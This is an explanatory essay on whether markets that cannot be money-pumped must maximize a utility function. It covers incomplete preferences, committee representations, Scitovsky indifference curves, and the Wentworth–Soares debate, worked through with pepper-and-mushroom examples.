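# Markets that cannot be money-pumped and yet maximize no single utility function

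## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent likes better. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe consistent choosers. A person, a firm or a machine has a utility function in this sense if it always chooses the available option with the highest number. According to one well-known argument, any agent that nobody can trick out of its resources must behave as if it were maximizing some utility function.

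Financial markets are an obvious place to test the argument. Easy money is notoriously hard to extract from them, so they ought to be maximizing something, but it is far from clear what. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), started from this puzzle. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) remark in *Why Not Subagents?* that if the world's financial markets have a utility function, working out what it is looks pretty central to understanding them.

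Wentworth's initial position, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), was that a market that cannot be money-pumped need not maximize a single utility function. No series of trades can drain resources from a market whose traders each maximize their own utility. The market as a whole can still lack a utility function, because the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and neither its total holdings nor its prices show that distribution.

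Wentworth gave up the claim in 2023, but other people now defend part of it against him.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

Two definitions of preference are common. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines preference by choices from a menu, so an agent prefers one pizza topping to another if it takes the first when offered both. Wentworth defines it by swaps, so a system prefers B to A if it would trade A away for B. A hungry person offered two slices will take one even if they have no preference between them, but someone who already holds a slice can refuse to trade it for the other, whichever one they hold. The swap definition therefore allows an agent to have no preference between some pairs of options.

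An agent's ranking is easy to express in numbers if the agent compares every pair of options and its comparisons never run in a circle. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of language models, reviews these standard conditions. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same ranking as 1, 10 and 500.

The sizes of the differences start to matter once outcomes are uncertain. Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a *lottery*, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by those probabilities:

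EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, for some assignment of utilities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) gives an example in which an apple is worth 1 to the agent, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, giving the agent an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble's expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple's 1, so the agent should accept.

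An agent can fit this pattern without ever doing the sum. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who approves every project that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every project above $600,000, with no projects in between. An observer can describe these choices with a price of $510,000 per life, or equally well with $590,000, even if the administrator never thought of a price. Similarly, a market could have a utility function without any trader knowing what it was.

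Utilities also have no natural zero or unit. An agent makes the same choices if you double all its utilities or add a million to each. This doesn't matter for a single agent, but it is a problem for a group, because Alice's and Bob's choices don't show whether one unit of her utility is bigger or smaller than one unit of his. Adding up the members' utility functions is therefore not enough to find the group's.

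### The four axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
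- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, with X likely enough, is better than Y, and another, with Z likely enough, is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability.

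The theorem does not show that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose money or suffer in any other way. That takes a further argument, and people usually call the results that are supposed to supply it *coherence theorems*. According to Arbital, their general form is that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must look consistent in some particular way, or else the agent incurs some particular penalty. In this debate, the consistency is expected-utility maximization, and the penalty is ending up with a strategy worse than another available to the agent.

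Wentworth's 2019 argument left out probabilities, and he described the extension to uncertain outcomes as wide open. Independence and continuity concern lotteries, so they play no part in the original claim, which depends almost entirely on completeness.

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, a remark that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes with approval. Many philosophers think rationality does not require it. Their reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is that rationality governs the judgments an agent actually makes and does not oblige the agent to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists do make a weaker demand, taken from Richard Jeffrey, that it be *possible* to fill in the missing rankings without violating any of the other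 axioms.

Missing preferences are easy to fill in when the options are few and the existing preferences contain no cycle. In one of Wentworth's examples, an agent likes plain cheese pizza least and pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom best, and has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone. Ranking either of these second and the other third *completes the preferences*, because both orders respect every preference the agent already has. But an agent doesn't necessarily act on a complete ranking just because someone could write one down, and much of the later dispute is about whether anything would push a group of traders to act on one.

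### A money pump

The standard way to show that a pattern of preferences is costly is to build a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He charges for only one of the swaps, but suppose the agent will pay a cent for each. After three swaps it has its original topping back and three cents less.

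Suppose an agent starts with a slice of mushroom pizza. It pays a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple, another cent to swap pineapple for onion, and a third to swap onion for mushroom. It now has mushroom again and three cents less. Repeating this a hundred times would cost it three dollars. No utility function could describe this agent's preferences, because it would have to assign onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion.

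A money pump works without a fee if the agent's exchange rates change from one trade to the next. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing.

Something is *inexploitable* if nobody can do this to it. The pizza pump works only because the preferences run in a circle, and any of the six possible orderings of the three toppings would stop it. So, it seems, would leaving two of the toppings unranked, as long as no circle remained: an agent that will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni cannot pay to go back and forth between them. (There is a subtler money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, and whether it succeeds is a separate question.)

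### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent with no preference between two things may not be indifferent between them, so giving both the same utility can be a mistake. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has written on incomplete preferences and AI, has a simple test that shows why.

A person with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have a *preferential gap*. If they are indifferent, any improvement to one option makes them prefer it. For example, someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills has no preference, but will take the first pot every time if a dollar is added to it. If they have a preferential gap, a small improvement to one option need not make them prefer it. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album, and quite possibly still have none when a dollar is added to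 the egg, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg without it.

No assignment of utilities can reproduce the second case. If "no preference" means equal utility, then the egg and the egg with the dollar each have the same utility as the album, and so the same utility as each other. This contradicts the preference for the egg with the dollar. Wentworth and Lorell generalize that an agent's preferences have no utility function whenever it prefers B to A and has no preference between a third option C and either A or B.

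Wentworth distinguished the two attitudes by looking at free swaps. He wrote that an indifferent agent will switch back and forth as long as switching is free, while an agent with a gap keeps whatever it has. This is a useful way to picture a gap, but it is less reliable than the dollar test because an indifferent agent might refuse free swaps too. Wentworth and Lorell point out that such an agent might want a small inducement to trade, much as a currency dealer buys at a slightly lower price than it sells. A large enough sweetener would persuade that agent to trade, but the same sweetener might not persuade an agent with a gap.

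### Never losing and never missing out

A system that trades peppers and mushrooms might refuse to give 1 mushroom for 1 pepper, then refuse to give 1 pepper for 2 mushrooms. It has not been money-pumped, since it holds just what it held before. But if it had made both trades, it would have ended up with one more mushroom and the same number of peppers.

A *certain gain* is an improvement, by the system's own standards, that an available series of trades would surely bring. Never passing up a certain gain is a more demanding standard than being impossible to pump, and people who say that an efficient system "can't be exploited" do not always make clear which they mean. Wentworth claimed in 2019 that markets cannot be pumped but do pass up certain gains.

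In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) names the two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain when its preferences merely permit the mistake. The egg and the album show why the difference between "compel" and "permit" matters. A person with a gap may swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone. They have then lost a dollar, even though their preferences didn't require either trade.

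The reasons to expect each standard in the real world differ. Wentworth expected the weaker one because evolution or competition tends to weed out systems that others can drain of resources. He saw no similar selection pressure against *path dependence*, where a system's choices depend on how it reached its present position. Nobody else profits from a missed gain, so it can go unnoticed, at least until someone inside the system sees what they could have had.

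### Better and worse for a group

"Better by the system's own standards" is clear enough for one agent who likes mushrooms. A market contains many agents, so economists' terms help explain what the phrase means there.

An *allocation* specifies what each member of a group holds, not just the group's totals. Suppose Alice has 3 peppers and 7 mushrooms, while Bob has 7 peppers and 3 mushrooms. Alice prefers peppers and Bob prefers mushrooms, so she trades him four mushrooms for four peppers. The totals are still 10 and 10, but the allocation has changed and both are better off. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off. An allocation is *Pareto-efficient* when no Pareto improvement is possible.

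An allocation can be efficient in this sense without being fair, and there are usually many efficient allocations. If Alice owns everything, the allocation is Pareto-efficient, because any transfer to Bob leaves her worse off. The same is true if Bob owns everything, and neither allocation is a Pareto improvement on the other. Adding one mushroom to Alice's pile improves the first allocation, but the result is still not a Pareto improvement on the allocation where Bob owns everything, since Bob would lose by the change. The example of the egg and the album has the same structure. A group that accepts a change only if no member loses by it (the *unanimity rule*) therefore has preferential gaps between allocations, even when every member has complete preferences about their own goods.

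Wentworth called the distribution of wealth *hidden state*, meaning internal facts that affect a system's choices but do not appear in its totals or prices. He argued that traders do not spontaneously give their wealth to one another, so a market has no preference between distributions and stays with the one it has.

### How the debate unfolded

- In 2019 Wentworth published *Why Subagents?*, with the position that a market can be inexploitable without maximizing any utility function.
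- He later defended the claim in a public debate with Yudkowsky and, the next morning, in conversation with Nate Soares, who held that sufficiently capable traders would not let their market pass up certain gains. Soares published a stylized dialogue based on both exchanges in March 2023, more than a year after they took place.
- On 20 February 2023 Thornley argued that no existing theorem shows that agents must be expected-utility maximizers to avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies worse than another open to them.
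- On 22 June 2023 Wentworth and Lorell reversed the 2019 position, crediting Soares, and argued that the traders would sign contracts that give the market a single utility function.
- On 30 August 2023 Petersen replied that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies without completing those preferences.

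## How a market as a whole accepts or refuses a trade

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts with a committee ordering a pizza before turning to markets. The committee has two members and four options: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, or both toppings. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. Under the unanimity rule, they change the order only if the change leaves neither of them worse off.

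The committee ends up with the same preferences as in the earlier pizza example, with plain cheese at the bottom and both toppings at the top. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the pepperoni lover would lose, and it won't make the reverse swap either.

Wentworth draws these preferences as a graph, with arrows from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The committee prefers one pizza to another exactly when following the arrows leads from the second to the first. The arrows don't lead from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni, so the committee keeps whichever it has. Because the graph has no cycles, nobody can charge the committee for a series of trades that ends with the pizza it started with.

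The same preferences can be plotted on two axes, one for each member. The horizontal coordinate is 1 if the pizza has pepperoni and 0 if it doesn't, and the vertical coordinate is the same for mushrooms. Cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both at (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap that moves the pizza up or to the right, as long as it doesn't also move it down or to the left. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom moves the pizza up and to the left, so one member blocks it.

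Each of the two ways of completing these preferences adds a comparison that the committee doesn't make. But if you keep only what the two complete rankings agree on, the additions drop out and the committee's actual preferences are left.

### How many members a committee needs

Wentworth claims that a committee under the unanimity rule can represent any preferences that have no cycles, and that the committee is finite if there are finitely many options. The mathematics behind this claim is much older, and Bossert's *Intersection Quasi-Orderings* (1999) sets out the main results. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any partial ranking without cycles can be extended to a complete one. In 1941 Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved that every such partial ranking consists of exactly the comparisons on which some collection of complete rankings agrees.

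If an agent doesn't rank X against Y, one way of completing its preferences puts X above Y and another puts Y above X. In a committee with one member for each possible completion, all the members agree about any pair that the agent ranks, and at least two disagree about any pair that it doesn't. To handle indifference, Bossert groups the options that the agent considers equally good and applies the 1941 theorem to the groups.

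A committee with one member for every completion usually has far more members than it needs. The *order dimension* of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce them. It is 1 for an agent with a utility function and 2 for the pizza committee.

Sometimes two members are too few. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, works through a case with six options that needs three. Translated into pizza, the options are pepperoni, mushroom, onion and the three possible pairs of these toppings. The agent prefers each pair to either of its toppings alone and has no other preferences.

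The market doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom-and-onion, so at least one member must prefer pepperoni. No such member can also prefer mushroom to pepperoni-and-onion, because their preferences would then form a circle: they would prefer pepperoni to mushroom-and-onion, like mushroom-and-onion at least as much as mushroom, prefer mushroom to pepperoni-and-onion, and like pepperoni-and-onion at least as much as pepperoni. The market has three missing rankings of this kind, and each needs a different member.

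Candeal also shows that no finite committee is enough if the pattern continues through infinitely many options, which is why Wentworth restricted his claim to finite menus. *Partial Orders of Dimension 2, Interval Orders, and Interval Graphs* (Baker, Fishburn and Roberts, 1970) shows that two members are enough exactly when the unranked pairs can be ranked so that they form a consistent ordering of their own.

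### Gambles and the status quo

Committees can handle lotteries as well. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the other conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and dropped completeness. In place of a single utility function, the agent then has a set U of them. It likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q if and only if every function in the set agrees:

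p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ ≥ q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + … + qₙuₙ, for every u in U

Here p₁ and q₁ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to the first outcome, and so on.

In the pizza committee example, each member assigns every pizza a utility of 1 or 0, as on the axes. A coin flip between pepperoni and mushroom has an expected utility of 0.5 for each member. A 60% chance of both toppings, with plain cheese otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6 for each, so the committee prefers it to the coin flip. Pepperoni for certain has a utility of 1 for one member and 0 for the other, so the committee doesn't rank it against either gamble.

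This theorem covers only part of the extension to uncertainty that Wentworth called wide open. It assumes independence and continuity, whereas he wanted to derive a committee from the fact that nobody can money-pump the system.

Neither theorem specifies what an agent does when its committee disagrees. A rule for this case comes from *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which the economist Truman Bewley first circulated in 1986. He studied people who don't know the probabilities they face and so consider a range of them. They prefer one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the range. Bewley added an assumption he called *inertia*: a person stays with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

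Suppose you think the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 40% and 60%. Someone offers to sell you a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it rains. At 40% the ticket is worth only 40 cents, so you don't buy it. If you already owned the ticket, you wouldn't sell it for 50 cents either, because at 60% it is worth 60 cents.

Bewley writes that inertia does not follow from rationality, since it would be just as rational to move to an alternative that you can't compare with your present position. But a person who chose haphazardly among such alternatives could end up choosing in a circle and be money-pumped, and inertia prevents this. Inertia also means that you need to know someone's starting position, as well as their preferences, to predict what they will do.

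### Whether the committee has to exist

These theorems show that certain preferences look as if they came from a committee, but not that a committee exists. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, lists several reasons why preferences might be incomplete: an observer may have only partial information about them, the decision maker may be unable to make fine distinctions, or there may be many decision makers who disagree. The committee has actual members only in the last case. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) likewise presents unanimity among complete rankings as one possible interpretation of incomplete preferences, and separately mentions economic examples in which the decision maker really is several agents.

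Different committees can make the same choices. Suppose the pizza committee gains a third member who values each topping half as much as the original member who likes it most. The new member never changes a decision, because any swap that leaves neither of the others worse off leaves the new member no worse off. So an observer who sees only the committee's choices can't tell how many members it has.

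Wentworth was more ambitious about people. He suggested that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers, and he expected a full scan of a brain to reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than one. This may be right, but it is a guess about brains and the theorem gives it little support. (A commenter on *Why Subagents?* proposed a looser version, in which some parts of the mind are merely strong enough to block some decisions.)

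It matters whether the members exist because only real members can make deals with each other. In a market, of course, they do exist.

### Why a market needs no vote

The unanimity rule holds in a market without a formal vote, as long as each trader controls their own goods and cares only about their own holdings. An outsider who wants mushrooms must get them from a trader who owns some, and that trader will refuse if the price is too low. Traders who take no part keep what they had. So any trade that goes through leaves every trader at least as well off as before.

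Bewley had to assume inertia for a single person, but in a market it follows from ownership, because Alice doesn't give her wealth to Bob and Bob can't take it.

The traders can also rearrange goods among themselves to make an outside offer work. Suppose an outsider offers 4 mushrooms for 4 peppers. Alice might supply all the peppers, or Bob might, or they might supply two each and then swap some of the mushrooms. The outsider sees the same trade each time, but the changes inside the market differ. Under Wentworth's rule, the market accepts the offer if at least one of the possible internal changes leaves no trader worse off.

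This fails when a trade affects people who aren't part of it. If Alice sells her field to a firm that burns rubbish on it, Bob has to breathe the smoke, and nobody needed his consent. In a milder case, an outsider buys most of Alice's mushrooms just before Bob was going to buy some, so Bob has to pay more for them elsewhere. He still owns everything he owned before, but his prospects are worse. A market with many such effects is not a committee under the unanimity rule, and some of its trades will make members worse off.

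### Alice's market and Bob's market

Suppose again that Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. For someone holding p peppers and m mushrooms, their utilities are:

Alice: log p + ½ log m

Bob: ½ log p + log m

The logarithms are to base 10. They make each extra pepper worth less than the one before, so someone with plenty of peppers is willing to trade some for mushrooms.

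At first Alice and Bob have only a few crumbs of each good. They can't start with nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Then a crate of 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms arrives. It goes to Alice in one history and to Bob in another, but the market's total holdings are the same either way.

An outsider now offers the market 50 peppers for 36 mushrooms. If Alice has the crate, accepting would take her from 100 of each to 150 peppers and 64 mushrooms. Her utility changes by

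log 1.5 + ½ log 0.64 = 0.176 − 0.097 = +0.079

so she accepts. If Bob has the crate, the same trade changes his utility by

½ log 1.5 + log 0.64 = 0.088 − 0.194 = −0.106

so he refuses. Alice can't rescue the deal by offering Bob a share of her gains, because he would be worse off even if he kept all 150 peppers and all 64 mushrooms.

No utility function over the market's totals can fit both histories. Alice's market moves from (100, 100) to (150, 64), so the function would have to assign the second pair of totals a higher number. Bob's market would accept the reverse trade, so the function would have to assign the first pair a higher number. An outsider can't profit from this by trading one way with Alice's market and the other way with Bob's, because they are alternative histories of one market, and going from one to the other would require Alice to give Bob her crate.

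Soares's published dialogue makes the same point with different figures, but swaps two of them. With mushrooms at 3 peppers each, the dialogue has Alice content with 1.5 peppers for every mushroom she holds, and Bob with 6. With these utilities, one more mushroom is worth p/(2m) peppers to Alice, which equals 3 when she has 6 peppers per mushroom. To Bob it is worth 2p/m peppers, which equals 3 when he has 1.5.

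In the dialogue, an outsider then offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, or 2.5 peppers each. If the holdings were right, Alice and Bob would both value a mushroom at 3 peppers, and neither would sell for 2.5. With the holdings the dialogue gives them, Alice accepts and Bob refuses, but only because a mushroom is then worth 0.75 peppers to her and 12 to him. The conclusion still holds, but the two markets no longer have the same price.

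Prices also differ in the crate example. A mushroom is worth half a pepper in Alice's market and 2 peppers in Bob's, so an observer who saw prices as well as totals could work out who had the crate. It is therefore unclear whether the distribution of wealth counts as hidden state.

It does once there are more traders. Add Carol, who likes both goods equally and has utility log p + log m. Suppose she owns almost everything in the market, 270 peppers and 90 mushrooms, so a mushroom is worth 3 peppers to her. In another history, Alice has 180 peppers and 30 mushrooms, Bob has 90 peppers and 60 mushrooms, and Carol has almost nothing. The totals are the same, and so is the price, because a mushroom is also worth 3 peppers to both Alice and Bob.

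Now an outsider offers 360 peppers for 50 mushrooms. Carol accepts, because her utility goes up whenever the product of her two holdings does, and 630 × 40 is more than 270 × 90. Alice and Bob refuse, because they would need about 395 peppers, however they divided them, to give up 50 mushrooms without either of them losing. An observer who knew only the totals and the price could not have predicted whether the market would accept.

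### Scitovsky's curves

Economists faced this problem long before Wentworth. An *indifference curve* joins all the combinations of goods that a person likes equally, and trade theorists wanted to draw similar curves for whole countries. The economist Tibor Scitovsky proposed a version in papers of 1941 and 1942, according to the profile *Tibor de Scitovsky, 1910-2002* on the HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought.

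Each of Scitovsky's *community indifference curves* is defined by a fixed level of utility for each member of the group. For each total number of mushrooms, the curve shows the smallest total number of peppers that could give everyone their level if they divided the goods as well as possible. The market accepts an offer if the new totals lie above the curve for its members' current levels of utility, and refuses if they lie below it.

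The curve for a market with 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms depends on who has them. The table shows how many peppers the market must receive in exchange for 36 mushrooms so that nobody loses.

| Who holds the goods | Peppers needed for 36 mushrooms | Answer to an offer of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has nearly everything | 25 | Accept |
| Alice has 67 peppers and 33 mushrooms, Bob has the rest | about 60 | Refuse |
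| Bob has nearly everything | about 144 | Refuse |

All three curves cross at (100, 100). One person's indifference curves can never cross. If two of them met, everything on both curves would be exactly as good as the meeting point, so they would have to be the same curve.

Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, proved that community indifference contours do not exist, and then discussed what Scitovsky's curves are. The two are consistent because a Scitovsky curve exists for each distribution of utility, but no single set of curves covers all distributions. Pierre Lemieux, in a commentary on Samuelson's article, explains that society can be indifferent between two totals only if the distribution of goods among individuals stays the same.

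Scitovsky also found a paradox from the same crossing. Nicholas Kaldor had proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose Alice holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms in one position, and Bob holds 150 peppers and 64 mushrooms in the other. Moving from Alice's position to Bob's passes Kaldor's test, because Bob could give Alice 130 peppers and all 64 mushrooms, which she prefers to what she had, and still have 20 peppers. Moving back also passes, because Alice could give Bob 99 of each good, which he prefers to what he had, and keep one of each. By Kaldor's test, each position is therefore an improvement on the other.

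A group that followed Kaldor's test could repeat this cycle forever. Real traders don't, because they insist on actually receiving the compensation.

### Totals or allocations

Soares thought the example of Alice and Bob proved less than Wentworth supposed. He replied that the natural guess is that the market has preferences over allocations, and that nobody had claimed traders with preferences over goods must add up to an agent with preferences over total goods. A market can reasonably treat "Alice gains 50 peppers and loses 36 mushrooms" differently from "Bob gains 50 peppers and loses 36 mushrooms", since these are different outcomes. In Soares's view, the hidden state appears only because someone has added up the holdings and ignored who holds what.

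This is a good reply to the argument about totals, and Wentworth had already used much the same approach in 2019. One of his examples is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The apparent reversal disappears if you split "New York" into "New York, having come from DC" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia", and do the same for Boston. Wentworth noted that you can always remove path dependence by splitting states until each one includes whatever part of the past still matters.

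But splitting the states creates gaps in the revealed preferences, because the traveller can't go directly from "New York, having come from DC" to "New York, having come from Philadelphia" and so never chooses between them. For a market, the corresponding states are the allocations in which Alice has the crate and those in which Bob has it.

We can reuse the pizza committee's axes, with Alice's utility on one and Bob's on the other. When Alice accepts the 50 peppers, her market moves from 3 to 3.079 on her axis. Bob's market stays at 3 on his axis, because accepting would lower it to 2.894. The contradiction over totals is gone, but the preferential gap between Alice's allocations and Bob's remains.

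Wentworth answered that a market with preferences over allocations still has no utility function, because its preferences are incomplete. He gave as an example a pair of trades that the market would refuse separately, even though Alice and Bob could both gain from making them together. Soares denied that sufficiently capable traders would refuse these trades.

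## Why the market cannot be money-pumped, and when it can

Wentworth stated in *Why Subagents?* that a committee under the unanimity rule cannot be exploited and that markets work the same way, but he gave no proof. The proof for markets is short, but it depends on an assumption he didn't spell out, that the traders have already made every deal with each other that would benefit them.

### The proof

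Assume three things:

- Every trader wants more of each good.
- The starting allocation is Pareto-efficient.
- Each trade that the market accepts leaves no trader worse off.

Then no series of accepted trades can leave the market with smaller totals, meaning less of some good and no more of any other.

To see why, suppose Alice starts with 67 peppers and 33 mushrooms and Bob starts with 33 peppers and 67 mushrooms. With the utilities from the previous section, a mushroom is worth about one pepper to each of them, so they have nothing to gain by trading with each other. Suppose a series of deals with outsiders then leaves the market with 99 peppers and 100 mushrooms. No deal made Alice or Bob worse off, so both are at least as well off as when they started.

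If Alice were then given the missing pepper, she would be better off than at the start, Bob would be no worse off, and between them they would again hold 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. This would be a way to divide the original goods that helps Alice at no cost to Bob, which cannot exist because the starting allocation was efficient. The series of deals is therefore impossible.

The argument works for any number of traders and goods. It requires only that each trader's ranking be consistent enough that a series of steps, none of which leaves the trader worse off, cannot end somewhere worse than it started. It doesn't use probabilities or the sizes of anyone's utilities.

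The third assumption fails when a deal affects someone who isn't part of it, and then an outsider can pump the market. Suppose a firm pays Alice 1 pepper for the right to burn rubbish on her field for a week, and then charges Bob 2 peppers not to burn any. The air is as clean as before, but the market has lost a pepper, and the firm can do the same thing again the next week.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a similar result for a single agent. If an agent's preferences contain no cycles, nobody can force it into a sure loss, even if it never looks beyond the next trade. A market that accepts only Pareto improvements has no cycles in its preferences over allocations, so it never ends up with an allocation that ranks below the original. It can still lose goods overall, because if the original allocation was wasteful, everyone might prefer a new one that contains fewer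 goods. This can't happen if the original allocation was efficient.

### Histories that fork but do not loop

By the same reasoning, if a series of trades returns the totals to their starting values, every trader ends with the same utility they began with. No one's utility can have fallen, and if anyone's had risen, the new allocation would be a Pareto improvement that uses only the original goods.

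For Alice and Bob, the holdings must be the same too. Each extra pepper or mushroom is worth less to them than the one before, so if they like two different bundles equally, they like the bundle halfway between them more. If the trades had left them with different holdings of equal value, holdings halfway between the old and the new would have made them better off with the same totals of peppers and mushrooms.

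The market can still end up in different states depending on its history. Suppose an outsider offers 30 peppers for 10 mushrooms, about three times what the mushrooms are worth to Alice and Bob. The market accepts, and most of the gain could go to either trader. The market holds 130 peppers and 90 mushrooms either way, but its later choices will depend on who gained more. If the traders have divided the goods efficiently, no series of accepted trades leads from one of these allocations to the other, because one trader would have to lose. Path dependence alone therefore doesn't make a market exploitable.

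### A middleman between Alice and Bob

Now drop the assumption that the starting allocation is efficient. Alice and Bob have 50 peppers and 50 mushrooms each, and for some reason they don't trade with each other. A middleman offers Alice x peppers for one mushroom. She is no worse off if

log(50 + x) + ½ log 49 ≥ log 50 + ½ log 50

which is true once x reaches about 0.51. The middleman then offers the mushroom to Bob for y peppers. He is no worse off if

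½ log(50 − y) + log 51 ≥ ½ log 50 + log 50

which is true as long as y is no more than about 1.94. The middleman can therefore keep up to 1.43 peppers. The market still has 100 mushrooms, but it now has only 98.57 peppers, even though neither trade made anyone worse off.

The middleman can repeat this, but the margin shrinks as Alice runs low on mushrooms and Bob runs low on peppers. If the middleman always pays Alice the least she will take and charges Bob the most he will pay, the margin reaches zero after about 15.7 mushrooms.

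| | At the start | After the middleman's last trade |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 60.4 peppers, 34.3 mushrooms |
| Bob | 50 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 28.9 peppers, 65.7 mushrooms |
| Market | 100 peppers, 100 mushrooms | 89.3 peppers, 100 mushrooms |

The middleman has about 10.7 peppers, and Alice and Bob are exactly as well off as before. If they had swapped 17 of Alice's mushrooms for 17 of Bob's peppers, both would have been better off and the market would have lost nothing.

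This is a money pump if you count the market's totals, since it has lost a tenth of its peppers. The market has lost nothing when judged by its allocations, though it has passed up a guaranteed gain. So if a market fails to make all the gains it could from internal trade, an outsider can take them.

### Measuring what an outsider could take

The French economists Maurice Allais and Gérard Debreu developed measures of this kind of waste. Allais's *distributable surplus* is the largest amount of one chosen good that someone could take from the traders without making anyone worse off, if the traders redistributed the remaining goods among themselves. With peppers as the chosen good, Alice and Bob's surplus is the 10.7 peppers that the middleman took.

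In 1951, Debreu proposed the *coefficient of resource utilization*, the smallest fraction of the market's goods that could give everyone their current utility if every good were reduced in the same proportion. Alice and Bob could keep their current utility with 94.5 peppers and 94.5 mushrooms between them, if Alice had 63 of the peppers and Bob had 63 of the mushrooms. Their coefficient is therefore about 0.945, and an outsider could take up to 5.5 of each good.

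Both measures show how far the market's totals are from the Scitovsky curve for its members' current utilities. Allais measures the distance straight down, in peppers, and Debreu measures it along the line towards zero. When the allocation is efficient, the totals lie on the curve, so Allais's surplus is zero and Debreu's coefficient is 1. As proved above, an outsider can't take anything from such a market.

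Theory gives good reason to expect markets to be close to this point. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu showed in 1951 that an allocation is efficient if everyone trades as much as they want at the same prices. According to the economist Mandler, this result requires only that people's preferences are transitive and that there is always some small change each person would welcome. He adds that when firms have to discover information, more assumptions are needed, including that people start with the same beliefs and dislike risk.

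Competition between middlemen has a similar effect. A rival could offer Alice 0.6 peppers for her first mushroom and charge Bob 1.8, and still make a good profit, and another rival could undercut that. As the margins shrink, more of the 10.7 peppers stay with Alice and Bob.

### When the winners could pay but don't

A group can also lose goods because it uses a different rule for accepting changes. Scitovsky found in 1941 that a change and its reverse can both pass Kaldor's test. An outsider can use this to money-pump the group.

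Suppose Alice has 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and Bob has only crumbs. An outsider offers the group 40 peppers for 36 mushrooms, on condition that Bob then gets everything, which would be 140 peppers and 64 mushrooms. Bob could give Alice 130 peppers and 63 mushrooms, which she likes better than what she had, and keep the rest. The change therefore passes Kaldor's test, even though Bob doesn't actually give her anything.

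The outsider then offers the 36 mushrooms back for 50 peppers, on condition that Alice gets everything. She would hold 90 peppers and 100 mushrooms. She could give Bob 80 peppers and 90 mushrooms, which he likes better than what he had, so this change passes too. Alice now has all the goods again, but with 10 fewer peppers. The outsider can run this cycle six times in total on the same terms, which leaves the group with 40 peppers.

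The pump stops if the winners actually compensate the losers. If Bob had given Alice her 130 peppers and 63 mushrooms, she would have refused the second offer, because she would be worse off even if she received all 90 peppers and 100 mushrooms the group would then have. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails.

### Consumers who change their minds

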